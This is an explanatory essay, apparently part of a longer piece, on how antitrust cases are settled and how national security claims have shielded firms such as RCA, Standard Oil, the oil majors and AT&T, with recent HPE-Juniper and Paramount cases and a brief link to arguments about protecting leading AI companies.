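# National security arguments for AI champions and the precedent of the AT&amp;T consent decrees

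## How antitrust cases are settled, and where national security enters

Antitrust law prohibits monopolization, cartels and mergers that harm competition. In the United States it consists mainly of the Sherman Act of 1890 and two statutes of 1914, the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act. Since the First World War, American companies facing cases under these laws have argued that the government should drop or soften the case because national defense depends on keeping the company intact. The statutes do not mention this indispensability claim. AT&T, the former telephone monopoly, is the best-known company to benefit from it, and people now make the same argument about the companies that train the most capable AI models. People often call a company that a government protects for such reasons a national champion.

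Many of these disputes have ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its own order so that it can punish a breach as contempt. When the government agrees not to break up a company, the decree usually contains the concessions the government obtains in return.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A monopolization suit rests on section 2 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiff must define a market and show that the defendant holds monopoly power in it, meaning the ability to raise prices or shut out rivals. Because size alone is legal, the plaintiff must also show that the defendant won or kept that power by excluding rivals, and not through a better product or luck. Proving this is slow because it means reconstructing years of a company's behavior. In the second AT&T case, the government called nearly a hundred witnesses and the company about 250, according to the presiding judge,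 Harold Greene, in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*. The two sides settled almost a year after the trial opened, before it had finished.

A merger challenge concerns future effects on competition. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, forbids an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly." Because the statute says "may," the challenger needs to show only an appreciable danger of harm. The challenger first makes a prima facie case, usually based on market shares. If the companies rebut it, the burden of producing evidence returns to the challenger.

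In 1963 the Supreme Court held that a merger can be presumed to harm competition if the merging firms' combined market share is 30 percent. The federal agencies' guidelines use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A market of ten equal firms has an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², or 2*ab*. The agencies presume harm when a merger raises the index by more than 100 points, to a level above 1,800.

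A recent case illustrates most of this process. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two ranked second and third, behind Cisco, in wireless networks for large organizations. The government's expert estimated that the merged firm would have a 26.7 percent share and that the concentration index would rise by 343 points, to 3,874, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). (Juniper's North American share was 10.7 percent, which leaves about 16 percent for HPE, and twice the product of the two shares is roughly 342.) The index figures were far above the guidelines' threshold, but the merged firm's share was a little below the Supreme Court's. Judge P. Casey Pitts, who wrote the order, took that as one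 sign that the government could lose.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division brings antitrust cases in federal court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a separate agency, shares the work and can also try cases before its own administrative judges. State attorneys general can sue under the federal statutes, as can injured companies and consumers, who collect three times their damages if they win.

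Each of these plaintiffs can continue its case after another settles. The Justice Department cleared Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, but 12 states sued anyway in July 2026 and dropped their challenge only in exchange for their own consent decree (Grantham-Philips 2026, *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout*). In the monopolization case against Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster, the Justice Department settled, but 34 states went to trial and won a unanimous verdict in April 2026. Even if a company convinces the federal government that it is important to national defense, other plaintiffs can still sue.

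### Structural and conduct remedies

A structural remedy changes what a firm owns, typically through a divestiture, the forced sale or separation of a business. A conduct remedy regulates the firm's behavior without breaking it up. Paramount's decree consists almost entirely of conduct remedies. The company must release at least 30 films in theaters in each of the first two years and 32 in each of the next three, and it must negotiate separately for the two companies' basic cable channels, according to Xinhua's *U.S. federal judge clears way for Paramount-Warner merger after approving states' settlement* (2026).

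Enforcers in the last three administrations have generally preferred structural remedies, arguing that conduct remedies amount to regulation, are hard to administer and leave the market as concentrated as before. The evidence mostly supports them. A 2013 study by the economist John Kwoka, which Pitts cites, found that merger remedies often failed to prevent price increases, and that remedies without a divestiture did substantially worse. The Live Nation case also counts against conduct remedies, because the Justice Department found that the company had repeatedly violated or circumvented the terms of a conduct decree in place since 2010.

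Licensing falls in between, because the firm stays whole but a rival gets technology it can build on. Under the settlement, HPE must sell a small business line, Instant On, and auction a perpetual license to the source code of Juniper's AI-based network management software. Up to 30 engineers can move to the licensee. The Antitrust Division's own officials had asked HPE to sell Juniper's whole wireless business along with the code, and offered to let HPE negotiate a license back from the buyer.

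### From complaint to termination

Most federal cases never reach trial. The Justice Department can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony before it sues, so both sides know roughly how strong the case is by then. In the investigation that led to its 1995 Microsoft decree, the department issued 21 such demands and reviewed a million pages. It then filed the complaint and the agreed decree together. Filing both together is routine. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group that favors strong enforcement, 78 of the department's 99 court-filed merger challenges in fiscal years 2011 to 2020 began this way.

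In other cases negotiation follows the complaint, as with HPE, which settled less than two weeks before trial. The parties file the proposed decree, the public comments, and the judge decides whether to sign. Once signed, the decree works like any other injunction. HPE must send the government monthly affidavits on its progress. If it does not sell Instant On promptly, the court can appoint a trustee chosen by the government to sell it. The 1982 AT&T decree let the Justice Department inspect the company's books and interview its employees.

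The court keeps jurisdiction over the decree, so either side can ask it to interpret or modify the terms. A defendant that wants relief over the government's objection must normally show a significant change in the facts or the law. The government can ask for tighter terms, and it got them from Live Nation in 2020. If the defendant breaks the decree, the government can seek contempt, as it did against Microsoft in 1997, and doesn't have to prove a new antitrust violation. HPE's decree lasts ten years, and the government has four more years after that to pursue earlier breaches. Paramount's decree lasts five years.

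Antitrust defendants sign consent decrees partly to avoid the cost and risk of trial, and partly to limit their exposure to private suits. If the government wins at trial, section 5 of the Clayton Act makes its judgment prima facie evidence for every private plaintiff with a claim over the same conduct, and each of them can ask for triple damages. The same section exempts consent judgments that a court enters before anyone has testified, and it keeps the settlement papers out of private cases. Decrees usually also include a clause stating that the defendant admits nothing. AT&T's 1982 decree came after months of testimony, too late for the statutory exemption, but it had its own clause barring its use as evidence or as an admission.

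### The Tunney Act

Until 1974 judges approved these settlements almost automatically. In 1971 the Nixon administration settled a challenge to the conglomerate ITT's purchase of an insurance company, amid allegations that ITT had pledged $400,000 to support the president's reelection. The White House tapes later supported the allegation. Congress was unhappy with this settlement and others, including the Justice Department's 1956 settlement with AT&T.

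The Tunney Act requires the Justice Department to publish a proposed decree at least 60 days before it takes effect. The department must also publish a competitive impact statement that explains the case, the remedy, any unusual circumstances behind the settlement and the alternatives the government "actually considered." The public can comment, and the government must respond. Within ten days of the filing, the defendant must disclose its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except those in which only its lawyers in the case dealt with the Justice Department. The court must then find that the decree is in the public interest. The Act covers only judgments that the United States proposes to a court, so it does not apply to the states' settlements or the FTC's administrative orders.

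Judges have disagreed ever since about how closely they may review a decree. Greene held in 1982 that a decree need not match what a court would order after a trial, since otherwise no defendant would settle, but that a case as large as AT&T's called for closer scrutiny than usual. In 1995 another judge refused to sign the Microsoft decree, in part because he thought the government had asked for too little. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia overruled him in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (FindLaw). It held that a judge could ask whether a decree was clear, workable and harmless to outsiders, but had to defer to the government's predictions about the remedy and could not fault it for claims it had chosen not to bring. Unless the decree made a mockery of judicial power, the judge was expected to sign it.

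In 2004 Congress found that limiting review to the "mockery" question misread the Act. It amended the Act so that courts "shall," rather than "may," consider a list of factors, including the decree's effect on competition, its enforcement provisions, its duration, any ambiguity in its terms and the likely effects of the alternatives. It also changed the catch-all at the end of the list from "any other considerations" to "any other competitive considerations." The Vermont Law Review article *Mocking the Public Interest* (2012) treats the original text as already calling for a fresh decision by the judge.

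The HPE case tested the amended law harder than any earlier one. Thirteen state attorneys general intervened and obtained documents and testimony. These showed that the Antitrust Division had rejected HPE's terms, and that HPE had then gone to the Division's superiors in the Justice Department, who settled. Pitts found that both sides had broken the Act's disclosure rules. He also said he owed the government only the deference due to an experienced agency and to a party's view of its own interests, but he still approved the decree. The Act gives a judge no power to stop the government from dismissing its case, so he compared the settlement with the possibility of no remedy at all, which would be worse than a weak one.

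In The Sling's *The Fatally Flawed HPE-Juniper Decision*, a law professor whose work the order cites accused the court of blessing corruption. Legal experts in the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) asked whether the statute was a dead letter. Calling it one seems too strong, given how much the proceeding brought to light, but the comparison Pitts used will favor almost any settlement that a determined administration wants.

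### Where national security comes in

None of these statutes gives a defendant a national security defense, and the Supreme Court has rejected similar defenses. Engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and dentists argued that their boycott protected public health. In the engineers' case, in 1978, the Court called the argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. A company can argue that it did not harm competition, but not that national security justified the harm.

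Security arguments instead enter outside the trial, first in the decision to sue or to keep suing, which belongs to the executive branch. That branch also runs the military and the intelligence agencies. On May 21, 2025, while settlement talks were going badly, HPE's chief legal officer and a lobbyist met the deputy director of the CIA and the Pentagon's top policy official. HPE argued that a bigger American networking company would serve national security. Gail Slater, then head of the Antitrust Division, rejected the idea that forming national champions would serve it. Around the time her superiors settled the case, the CIA's director and other intelligence officials were expressing support for HPE. HPE left its security meetings out of its Tunney Act disclosure, saying they were not about the settlement, but Pitts ruled that it should have reported them.

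National security can also enter when a judge chooses a remedy, and the law allows it more readily at this stage. Courts have long held that, among remedies that would work, a judge should pick the one that does the least damage to other public interests. Greene relied on that rule in 1982 and named national defense among the interests that the AT&T decree would affect. The decree itself required the separated local telephone companies to keep a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. It is less clear that a judge could weigh defense so freely today, because Greene was reading the Act before Congress inserted the word "competitive." The amended text does still tell the court to consider the effect on "the public generally." Pitts gave no weight to HPE's offer to invest $70 billion in the United States, because it was unrelated to the market in the case.

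Agencies can also write to the court. In 2019 the Justice Department, with a supporting statement from the Defense Department, backed the chip designer Qualcomm on appeal against the FTC. The appeals court mentioned the security concerns when it paused the order against Qualcomm, then decided the case on antitrust grounds alone. National security also enters through laws other than antitrust. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, and President Trump blocked Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm on its advice in 2018. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can exempt certain agreements among competitors from antitrust law.

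Noah Phillips, then an FTC commissioner, saw those separate statutes as the reason to keep security out of antitrust. In *Championing Competition*, a speech to the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Phillips (2020) called antitrust an imperfect tool for security goals and argued that the other laws put security experts in charge and make them politically accountable for their decisions. He said antitrust enforcers should listen to the Pentagon as a customer but not let it decide cases. He also thought that protecting champions from competition would weaken the economy on which American power depends.

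Phillips cites two people who, unlike him, think antitrust enforcers should take national security into account, but who reach opposite conclusions about the large technology companies. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman wants to break them up because he thinks a less concentrated industry would serve the country better against China. Jon Bateman warned in 2019 that antitrust action against them threatened national security. Their disagreement supports Phillips's point that antitrust lawyers are poorly placed to settle the question.

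His division of labor leaves a gap. The foreign investment committee can stop a foreign buyer but has no say over a domestic breakup. If splitting a company would damage a system the military relies on, the antitrust case may be the only place to prevent that, and Greene's rule about remedies gives the judge some room to do it. In the AT&T case, Greene had heard most of the evidence and received over six hundred public comments before he ruled on the decree. HPE's security claim never went to trial, and the public learned of the meetings behind it only because the states sought information about them.

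## Radio, rubber and oil: security bargains from 1919 to 1953

In 1919 the government, rather than the company as in HPE's case, made the security argument to General Electric (GE), and the result was a new company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA).

### The Navy and RCA

GE made the Alexanderson alternator, then the best long-distance radio transmitter. After the First World War, the British Marconi company tried to buy exclusive use of it, offering just over $3 million for 24 transmitters and then another $1 million toward development costs. Britain already dominated the world's telegraph cables, and Marconi's American affiliate had dominated commercial radio in the United States before the war.

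*The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963), a chapter of the Navy's official history, describes how naval officers stopped the sale. Rear Admiral William Bullard, the director of naval communications, and Commander Stanford Hooper met GE's executives in New York on April 7 and 8, 1919. Bullard argued that the sale would give Britain a monopoly of world communications. The directors replied that no American company could buy the machine and that they owed it to their stockholders to recover what GE had spent on it, but they still voted to end the talks. According to an account of the meeting in the magazine *Radio Broadcast*, Owen Young, who led for GE, concluded that it would be unpatriotic to go on with the British.

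Little of the security case was written down. Bullard told Young privately that President Wilson was behind the request. Young later recalled the reasoning that a country's influence would depend on shipping, petroleum and communications, and that radio was the field still worth contesting because Britain led in shipping and the United States in petroleum. Howeth found no record of Wilson's instructions, and nobody looked into the president's part until 1929, when both he and Bullard were dead. The distrust of Marconi was better supported. *The Navy and the Patent Situation* (Howeth, 1963) recounts that the company at first would only lease equipment to the Navy, and that its standard contract forbade customers to communicate with stations that used other companies' equipment.

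GE now had an expensive machine and no buyer. Young was willing to set up an American radio network around it, but thought the network would fail without a government charter granting it a monopoly. By May 30 a Navy officer and GE's patent attorney had drafted one. Under the draft, the Navy would urge Congress to give the new company a monopoly of low-frequency radio, the kind then used over long distances, and a senior naval officer would sit in on its board meetings. Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the Navy, declined to sign. He said he had the authority to do so, but wanted to consult the cabinet and Congress first because the draft seemed to create a monopoly. He would have preferred the government to own radio. GE went ahead without the charter, bought the British holding in American Marconi and incorporated RCA in October 1919.

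The government's side of the bargain therefore ended up in RCA's articles of incorporation. The articles barred foreigners from serving as directors or officers, capped foreign voting stock at 20 percent, and let the government take part in the company's affairs as far as the directors thought advisable. Bullard represented the government at 29 of the next 32 meetings. None of these terms limited what RCA could charge or whom it could refuse to supply, which soon became the Navy's main complaint.

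No company held enough patents to build a complete radio system, so in January 1920 the Navy asked GE and AT&T to reach an agreement, arguing that ships without vacuum tubes could not communicate properly in distress. The two companies licensed their radio patents to each other that July. United Fruit, which ran its own radio network, and Westinghouse joined in 1921, giving RCA access to more than 2,000 patents. RCA refused to sell tubes to competing ship-to-shore operators, or to shipowners who did not buy or lease its equipment or use its maintenance service. The Navy could no longer buy modern radios by competitive bidding, and in April 1921 it warned GE and AT&T that their agreement "may take on the appearance of furthering a monopoly rather than breaking it." RCA relented in 1922, but Howeth judged its terms too strict for any competitor to tolerate for long.

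Young, meanwhile, had adopted the security argument. In December 1921 he wrote to Edwin Denby, the next Navy secretary, that competing American stations for international traffic would be "in the interest of the foreigner and to the detriment of America." This is an indispensability claim in nearly its modern form, and the Navy did not accept it. Denby replied that security in wartime came first, and that this was a reason to avoid the international radio pool Young was proposing, because a pool would mix American interests with those of other governments. That same month Hooper, who had pushed harder than anyone for a single American company, told Senator Elihu Root that monopoly was a very bad thing.

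The Federal Trade Commission reported that RCA had a virtual monopoly, according to Time's *A Radio Monopoly?*, and on May 13, 1930 the Justice Department sued RCA, GE, Westinghouse and AT&T. *Big Business and Radio* (Archer, 1939) gives the fullest account of the case. Archer had access to RCA's files and openly admired its president, David Sarnoff. In his account, the companies argued that the patent pool had broken a deadlock and so opened up trade, rather than relying on national defense. Young warned the attorney general that unwinding the pool during the Depression would risk disaster. The 1919 bargain still helped RCA. The department announced that it had found nothing illegal in GE's founding of the company, and it agreed that no settlement should cripple RCA.

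With a trial imminent, the companies signed a consent decree on November 21, 1932, and the federal court in Delaware entered it as *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al*. As a structural remedy, GE and Westinghouse had to give up their RCA stock, half within three months and the rest within three years, and take their people off its board. As a conduct remedy, none of the companies could continue to treat its patent licenses from the others as exclusive. GE and Westinghouse together held 51 percent of RCA, according to Time's *Big Pool Punned*, and they forgave about half of the $17.9 million it owed them. RCA remained the pool's licensing agent, and the government challenged its patent licensing again in the 1950s with a criminal indictment, which Time covered, and a later settlement.

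Ten years after the decree, the Antitrust Division decided it had been a mistake and asked the court to cancel it. Maris (1942), in *United States v. Radio Corporation of America*, refused. The judge held that a consent decree binds the government as well as the defendants, even if the terms later look inadequate, because the attorney general's power to settle includes "the power to make erroneous decisions as well as correct ones." To cancel it, the government would have had to show that circumstances had changed. RCA's decree stayed in force until October 1985, when Latchum (1985), in *United States v. Radio Corp. of America, et al*, ended it at the company's request with the government's consent.

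### Standard Oil and synthetic rubber

In the rubber case the government used the security argument against the company. Starting in 1929, Standard Oil of New Jersey, the forerunner of Exxon, made a series of agreements with IG Farben, the German chemical combine. Broadly, Standard got rights outside Germany to IG's process for making oil from coal, and each company stayed out of the other's main business. Synthetic rubber counted as chemicals, which was IG's business. By early 1942 Japan had overrun the plantations that supplied most American rubber, and the country's shortage of synthetic rubber became a political scandal.

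On March 25, 1942, the Justice Department filed criminal and civil charges against Standard, several affiliates and some of its executives, and settled both the same day. Thurman Arnold, the head of the Antitrust Division, then told Senator Harry Truman's committee on the defense program that the cartel had held back American rubber. He said Standard had passed the Germans its knowledge of butyl, a synthetic rubber it had developed, while IG withheld what it knew about Buna, the type best suited to tires. Standard denied this, saying that the German connection had brought the United States technology it would otherwise have lacked, and that the company was settling to spare its managers a long trial in wartime.

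The government accepted no-contest pleas from the defendants and fines totaling $50,000, a trivial sum for what was then one of the world's largest companies, and it let Standard keep its businesses. In return, the government got compulsory licensing. Standard had to let others use the patents covered by the decree, including those on synthetic rubber, without royalties for the duration of the war and for reasonable royalties afterward.

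The decree seems to have played a limited role in the growth of the wartime rubber program, which made more than 700,000 tons in 1944 after almost nothing in 1941. Standard and the four big tire makers had already agreed in December 1941, under government sponsorship, to share patents and technical information on Buna rubber. The government also paid for most of the plants. The decree gave companies, including those outside the original group, a right of access to the patents that no longer depended on Standard's goodwill.

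### The wartime postponements

Five days before the Standard decree, the War and Navy Departments had won a broader concession. Attorney General Francis Biddle, Arnold and the secretaries of both departments set it out in a letter of March 20, 1942, which President Roosevelt approved. Officials would review antitrust investigations and suits that might interfere with war production, and the Justice Department would postpone any that the secretary of war or the navy thought would seriously interfere. If the two sides disagreed, the military view held unless the attorney general appealed to the president and won.

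The claim of necessity thus came from the military, as the customer. Companies could ask the services for help, and did, but they had to persuade an official to sign the claim. In return, the companies gave up only the protection they would have gained as time passed. The letter said that nobody would escape eventual prosecution, and Congress backed this up in October 1942 by suspending the statute of limitations for antitrust offenses.

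The outcomes of the cases varied. GE was indicted in 1940 over an agreement with Krupp, the German arms maker, that fixed the price of tungsten carbide, a hard material used in cutting tools. The trial did not begin until 1947, and the court convicted GE the next year but imposed only small fines. The government's broadest oil case, filed in 1940 against the American Petroleum Institute and the major companies, lay idle through the war and never regained momentum. The Justice Department dismissed it in 1951. Because evidence ages and priorities change, postponing a case can have the same effect as an acquittal, even though no official has decided that the company was innocent.

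### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Congress had also tried a different approach in a 1942 law on small business, which let the head of the War Production Board certify that a particular joint action was necessary to the war. Once he had done so, nobody could bring an antitrust case over it. Congress adapted the idea in the Defense Production Act, which President Truman signed in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Section 708 let the president invite competitors to form "voluntary agreements" for defense purposes, and shielded what they did under them from antitrust law.

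Here the government must claim necessity in advance and in writing. Under the section, which Congress rewrote in 1975 and later amended, an agreement requires a finding that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would serve the purpose. The companies accept supervision in exchange for protection. A federal employee must attend their meetings, the government keeps a full transcript, and the Justice Department and the FTC monitor what the companies do. Agreements expire after five years unless the government renews them.

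The protection is a defense that a company must prove if the government or a private party sues it. It covers only actions taken to develop or carry out the agreement, and excludes those meant to violate the antitrust laws. It would not protect a company that used the meetings to fix prices on unrelated products.

Section 708 is still law. Congress must periodically renew many of the Act's other powers, but the sunset clause exempts this section. The government has used it for wartime shipping, for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic and, from 2025, for nuclear fuel. Some people have proposed using it for cooperation among AI companies.

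### The oil cartel case

Oil companies were early users of the 1950 Act. When Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, American companies joined a voluntary agreement to coordinate supplies to friendly countries. In 1952 a Senate committee published an FTC staff report describing how seven large companies, five of them American, had divided world markets and controlled prices since the late 1920s. Truman authorized a grand jury that year, and some of the companies in the voluntary agreement came under criminal investigation for colluding.

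The State, Defense and Interior Departments objected. They argued in a January 1953 paper for the National Security Council that the companies were instruments of American foreign policy, and that a criminal case would damage their position in the Middle East and help the Soviet Union. The Justice Department replied that dropping the investigation would show the world that American opposition to cartels did not extend to its most important industry. Both arguments are hard to test, but the first had some support, since the dispute with Iran was unresolved and Washington wanted American companies to help settle it.

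Truman decided that month, days before leaving office, to end the grand jury and bring a civil suit instead. The chief prosecutor, Leonard Emmerglick, later testified that Truman told him he had acted on the word of General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, not his cabinet's advice. The companies no longer faced the threat of criminal conviction, and in return the government hoped they would cooperate in producing documents.

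The Eisenhower administration filed the civil case against the five American companies in April 1953, then asked the same five to join a consortium to run Iran's oil. In January 1954 the attorney general advised that joining would not violate the antitrust laws, and the five together took 40 percent of the consortium. That made it hard for the Justice Department to keep attacking joint production in the Middle East, which was central to the original complaint. Standard Oil of New Jersey and Gulf signed consent decrees in 1960, and Texaco in 1963. The decrees restricted price fixing and the division of markets but left the joint production ventures alone. The government dropped its case against the last two companies in 1968.

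### Postponement and exemption

Postponing a case leaves a company's past conduct illegal, so the government can return to it later and injured competitors can sue in the meantime. The 1942 arrangement bound only the Justice Department. An exemption makes specified conduct lawful while it lasts, which also blocks private suits over that conduct. Section 708 covers only joint conduct under a government-approved agreement, so it would be of little use to a company accused of building a monopoly by itself.

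A postponement may help a defendant more than an exemption does, although it looks like the smaller favor. An exemption comes with transcripts, government observers and an expiry date, whereas the companies that benefited from the 1942 letter had no obligations to the government while they waited. The oil companies received neither, but they faced a weaker kind of case, which a change in American policy then undercut.

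## How the Defense Department entered the AT&T case, 1949 to 1956

AT&T first asked the Justice Department to postpone the case, as the department had done for war contractors in 1942. When the department refused, AT&T asked the Pentagon to help end the case without a breakup and drafted the Pentagon's letter supporting that outcome.

### The Bell System and the 1949 complaint

AT&T was the parent company of the Bell System. Twenty-two local companies, such as Illinois Bell, provided telephone service in their own territories, and AT&T's Long Lines department connected them. Western Electric, which AT&T owned almost outright, made their equipment. Bell Telephone Laboratories, which AT&T and Western each half owned, did the research and designed new products. According to *Western Electric and the Bell System* (Iardella, 1964), a book for Western's new managers, many of the company's advertisements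 carried the motto "We work best because we work together." AT&T later made much the same argument to the Pentagon.

The Bell System handled 98 percent of American long-distance service and 85 percent of local service. State commissions and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated its telephone rates but had only indirect control over what Western Electric charged for equipment.

On January 14, 1949, the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western in federal court in New Jersey, accusing them of monopolizing the market for telephone equipment. In its 73-page complaint, which Time reported that month, the government said the Bell System's local companies bought only from Western and paid inflated prices. AT&T collected the profit as Western's owner, and the local companies then asked their regulators for higher telephone rates to cover the higher cost of equipment. Regulators generally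 let a telephone company recover its costs and earn a return on its investment, so AT&T could profit twice from an overpriced switchboard, first through Western's sale and then through telephone bills for as long as the switchboard stayed in service.

The government also charged that AT&T and Western had bought up some competitors, shut out others and held back inventions. Its example of an invention held back was the hand phone, which the Bell System developed in 1907 but did not make standard until 1927, Time reported when the case ended.

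The government wanted AT&T to sell Western, which would then be split into three competing manufacturers, and wanted Western to give up its half of Bell Labs. It also asked the court to make the Bell companies buy equipment by competitive bidding and to make AT&T license its patents.

Holmes Baldridge, who ran the Antitrust Division's general litigation section, later told Congress that the complaint had been largely his own project, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title should say Western Electric). Baldridge had been chief counsel to a federal investigation of the telephone industry in the 1930s and was frustrated that nobody had acted on it. The same history treats the suit as weak, because California's regulators had just found that Western's prices were 45 percent below the average of independent manufacturers'. That comparison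 helps AT&T less than it appears to, because the independents could sell only to the small part of the industry outside the Bell System and so probably had higher costs than a large manufacturer would. Western could undercut them and still charge more than it would have against two or three rivals of its own size.

### Sandia

Four months after the suit began, the government asked AT&T to manage Sandia Laboratory in Albuquerque, which did the engineering and assembly that turned nuclear devices into usable bombs. The University of California wanted to stop running the lab, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted a manager with factory experience. In a letter to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, on May 13, 1949, Truman (1949) called the job "an exceptional service in the national interest."

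*Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988), a history written for Sandia while AT&T still ran it, gives the fullest account of the negotiations. Leroy Wilson raised the antitrust suit at his first meeting with the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal. He asked how AT&T could take the job when the Justice Department was trying to break up the combination that made it suitable, and he wanted assurance that nobody would hold the contract against the company in court. The AEC's lawyers then met the head of the Antitrust Division, Herbert Bergson, who agreed that there was no antitrust reason to hold back. Wilson accepted the job on July 1, for no profit and no fee, and repeated his argument about the suit in his acceptance letter.

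AT&T may also have received a hint that the Justice Department had no plan to press the suit. In a memo dated August 15, Wilson recorded what Lilienthal had told him after seeing Truman. He thought Lilienthal had implied this, but noted that it was only an inference. The court record shows almost no activity between AT&T's answer to the complaint in April 1949 and the government's first demands for documents in the fall of 1951. A quiet understanding would explain the gap, but so would a lack of lawyers, since the Antitrust Division was short of money and was filing other cases.

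The documents from 1949 don't support the view that AT&T took on Sandia mainly to improve its position in the case, though some critics have suggested that motive. Wilson wanted it on record that the government had approached AT&T, and he worried that people would accuse the company of using the contract as "a wedge." Lab News (1974), Sandia's newspaper, concluded from the papers that the Bell System had not been entirely enthusiastic.

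But Bell Labs executives were involved in the government's choice of AT&T. Bell Labs' president, Oliver Buckley, sat on the AEC's General Advisory Committee, which strongly preferred the Bell System to the other candidates. Bell Labs' executive vice president, Mervin Kelly, had done the study that supported bringing in an industrial manager.

### From postponement to settlement

By 1952 the government was demanding documents while the country was fighting in Korea. On February 28, Kelly, by then president of Bell Labs, met Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett and asked him to help get the case suspended until the war ended. AT&T's counsel made the same request to Attorney General J. Howard McGrath that day. They argued that trial preparation was taking key people at Bell Labs and Western away from defense projects.

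On March 20, 1952, exactly ten years after the wartime letter, Lovett asked the Justice Department in writing to postpone the case indefinitely. The attorney general refused, which under the 1942 arrangement would have required an appeal to the president. The Defense Department kept pressing for a postponement for the rest of the year.

Most of the evidence for this episode and the ones that followed comes from the House Judiciary Committee's *Report of the Antitrust Subcommittee* (1959), which Greene quoted at length in his 1982 opinion on the second AT&T case. The subcommittee found that neither Lovett nor anyone else in the department had independently checked whether a trial would slow the war effort, or whether preparing for one would require the Bell System's defense staff. The department could have checked fairly easily by asking for the names of the people involved and the projects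 they worked on.

The Eisenhower administration took office in January 1953. Stanley Barnes, the new head of the Antitrust Division, inherited 144 active cases and wanted to clear them quickly. AT&T's executives and lawyers met Defense and Justice officials throughout the first half of the year. According to *History of Computer Communications*, Justice officials suggested that they would give up on separating Western Electric from AT&T, but needed something in return to avoid looking soft on monopolies.

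On June 27, AT&T's general counsel, T. B. Price, spoke to the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, at a judicial conference in White Sulphur Springs, West Virginia. According to Price's memorandum of the conversation, Brownell wanted to find some way to "get rid of the case" and thought the company could easily identify practices to give up "with no real injury" to its business.

The subcommittee took this as evidence that Brownell was willing to accept a token settlement, and accused him of partiality incompatible with his office. Price's memorandum is imperfect evidence, because he wrote it in March 1954, more than eight months after the conversation, when AT&T was negotiating and a promising remark from the attorney general was useful to it. But the case did end roughly as he described.

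That summer AT&T urged the Defense Department to intervene again, and the department asked the company for a memorandum explaining why ending the case should matter to the department. In early July AT&T delivered one written to look as if the department had produced it. The following week Secretary of Defense Charles E. Wilson (no relation to AT&T's Leroy Wilson) signed a letter to Brownell that was identical to the memorandum except for two fairly minor changes. According to the letter, cutting Western off would "effectively disintegrate the coordinated organization" on which critical defense projects depended, and would be contrary to the nation's vital interests.

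The security argument had changed since 1952. Lovett's request rested on the demands of preparing for trial in wartime, which would have ended with the fighting. The Korean armistice came on July 27, 1953, within weeks of Charles Wilson's letter. The government now argued on AT&T's behalf that the country needed the Bell System in one piece, a claim with no time limit. Leroy Wilson had made the same argument in 1949, but only to ask that Sandia not count against AT&T.

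### Was the claim sound?

The Bell System did important defense work. Western was the prime contractor for Nike, the Army's first antiaircraft guided missile, and so held the contract for the whole weapon system. Bell Labs did much of the design. Western also managed Sandia through a subsidiary. Soon after Charles Wilson's letter, Western received a major contract for SAGE, the Air Force's computerized network for tracking enemy bombers. By 1964, Iardella listed defense and space work as one of Western's two main goals, alongside serving the telephone companies.

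The best evidence for the claim is the AEC's reason for wanting AT&T. Lilienthal said that redesigning the bomb was "not something that could be done in a laboratory alone" and needed a production center with factory management. Bell Labs and Western together offered this. The government's proposal would have separated them, leaving AT&T with Bell Labs but not the factories. Splitting Western into three would also have divided its plants and engineers while they were working on Nike. Some delay seems likely, and in 1953 a delay in air defense could have been serious.

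But the letter also treated common ownership as the only way to keep designers and manufacturers working together, and the weapons programs suggest otherwise. Douglas Aircraft, a separate company, built the Nike missile under a subcontract. SAGE involved an even larger group, with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory doing much of the design and IBM making the computers. The military routinely used contracts to coordinate separately owned companies. AT&T would reply that somebody still had to integrate the work, and that Western and Bell Labs were good at it because they had done the same for the telephone network. Even if that is right, it supports keeping certain teams together and doesn't show why their owner also needed 22 local telephone companies.

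A narrower remedy could have met most of the concern. The court could have kept the military projects of Western and Bell Labs in one unit until the contracts ended, or delayed the sale. The 1956 decree, which Iardella prints in full, made similar exceptions. It exempted equipment made for the government or its contractors from the limits on Western's manufacturing, and let AT&T provide services to any federal agency. It also let any department or agency restrict, for reasons of national security, the technical information that AT&T had to give its licensees.

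The claim that a breakup would have done lasting damage was never tested. AT&T went on managing Sandia after it lost its local telephone companies in 1984, but that breakup left it with Western and Bell Labs, the combination at issue in 1953. The most likely harm in the 1950s was temporary disruption to a few very important projects. That risk might have justified a delay or a special exception, which the Pentagon could have defended with its own facts. It is a much weaker reason to leave the whole company intact indefinitely, especially when AT&T, which stood to benefit, had written the only analysis.

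### The FCC's advice

The Justice Department asked the FCC for a second opinion and told AT&T that it was doing so. AT&T immediately contacted each commissioner individually to explain its position. In the fall of 1955 the commission's staff drafted a reply, but the commissioners sent it back because they thought it made their powers sound too weak.

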